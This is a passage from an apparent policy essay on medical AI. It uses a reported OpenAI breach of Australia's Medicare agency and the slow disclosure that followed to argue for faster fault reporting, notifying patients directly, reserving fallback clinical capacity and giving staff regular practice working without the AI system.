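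OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent activity. It waited until 10 September to tell the agency that runs Medicare, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach occurred. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

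Up to 54 of those 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, about 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine passed inside the government. Faster emails would therefore have shortened only part of the delay. If a medical AI had been giving 20 patients a day the wrong dose, more than 1,600 would have received it by the time the first email arrived.

A developer of medical AI should exchange phone numbers with each clinic and the ministry, and each number should reach a named person who can act. The developer should call these contacts within 24 hours of suspecting a serious fault. Patients who need to do something, such as stop taking a tablet, should hear the same day from a person, in the private way they chose when they joined. The developer can tell other patients once it knows more, since a vague warning might scare people into stopping medicines they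 need. Everyone should eventually get a plain account of what went wrong.

### What care replaces it

A stopping rule is useless if nobody dares to apply it because patients would have nowhere to go. Babyl's patients could return to health centres that had stayed open, but patients would not have that option in a district that had closed clinics or let nurses go because of its AI. Before launch, the ministry should work out how many patients the remaining staff could see in a week and decide who would come first if there were too many. It should also reserve enough money for several months of extra nurses and transport, and keep it separate from the developer's funds in case the developer goes bankrupt.

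Staff also need practice working without the system, because a nurse who has relied on it for two years may be slow when it is off. A clinic could switch it off for one announced day every few months, with the developer on call for emergencies, and record how long patients wait and which ones staff lose track of. If Josephine is halfway through her cancer treatment on such a day, somebody at the clinic should be able to find her name, know when her next session is, and phone her.
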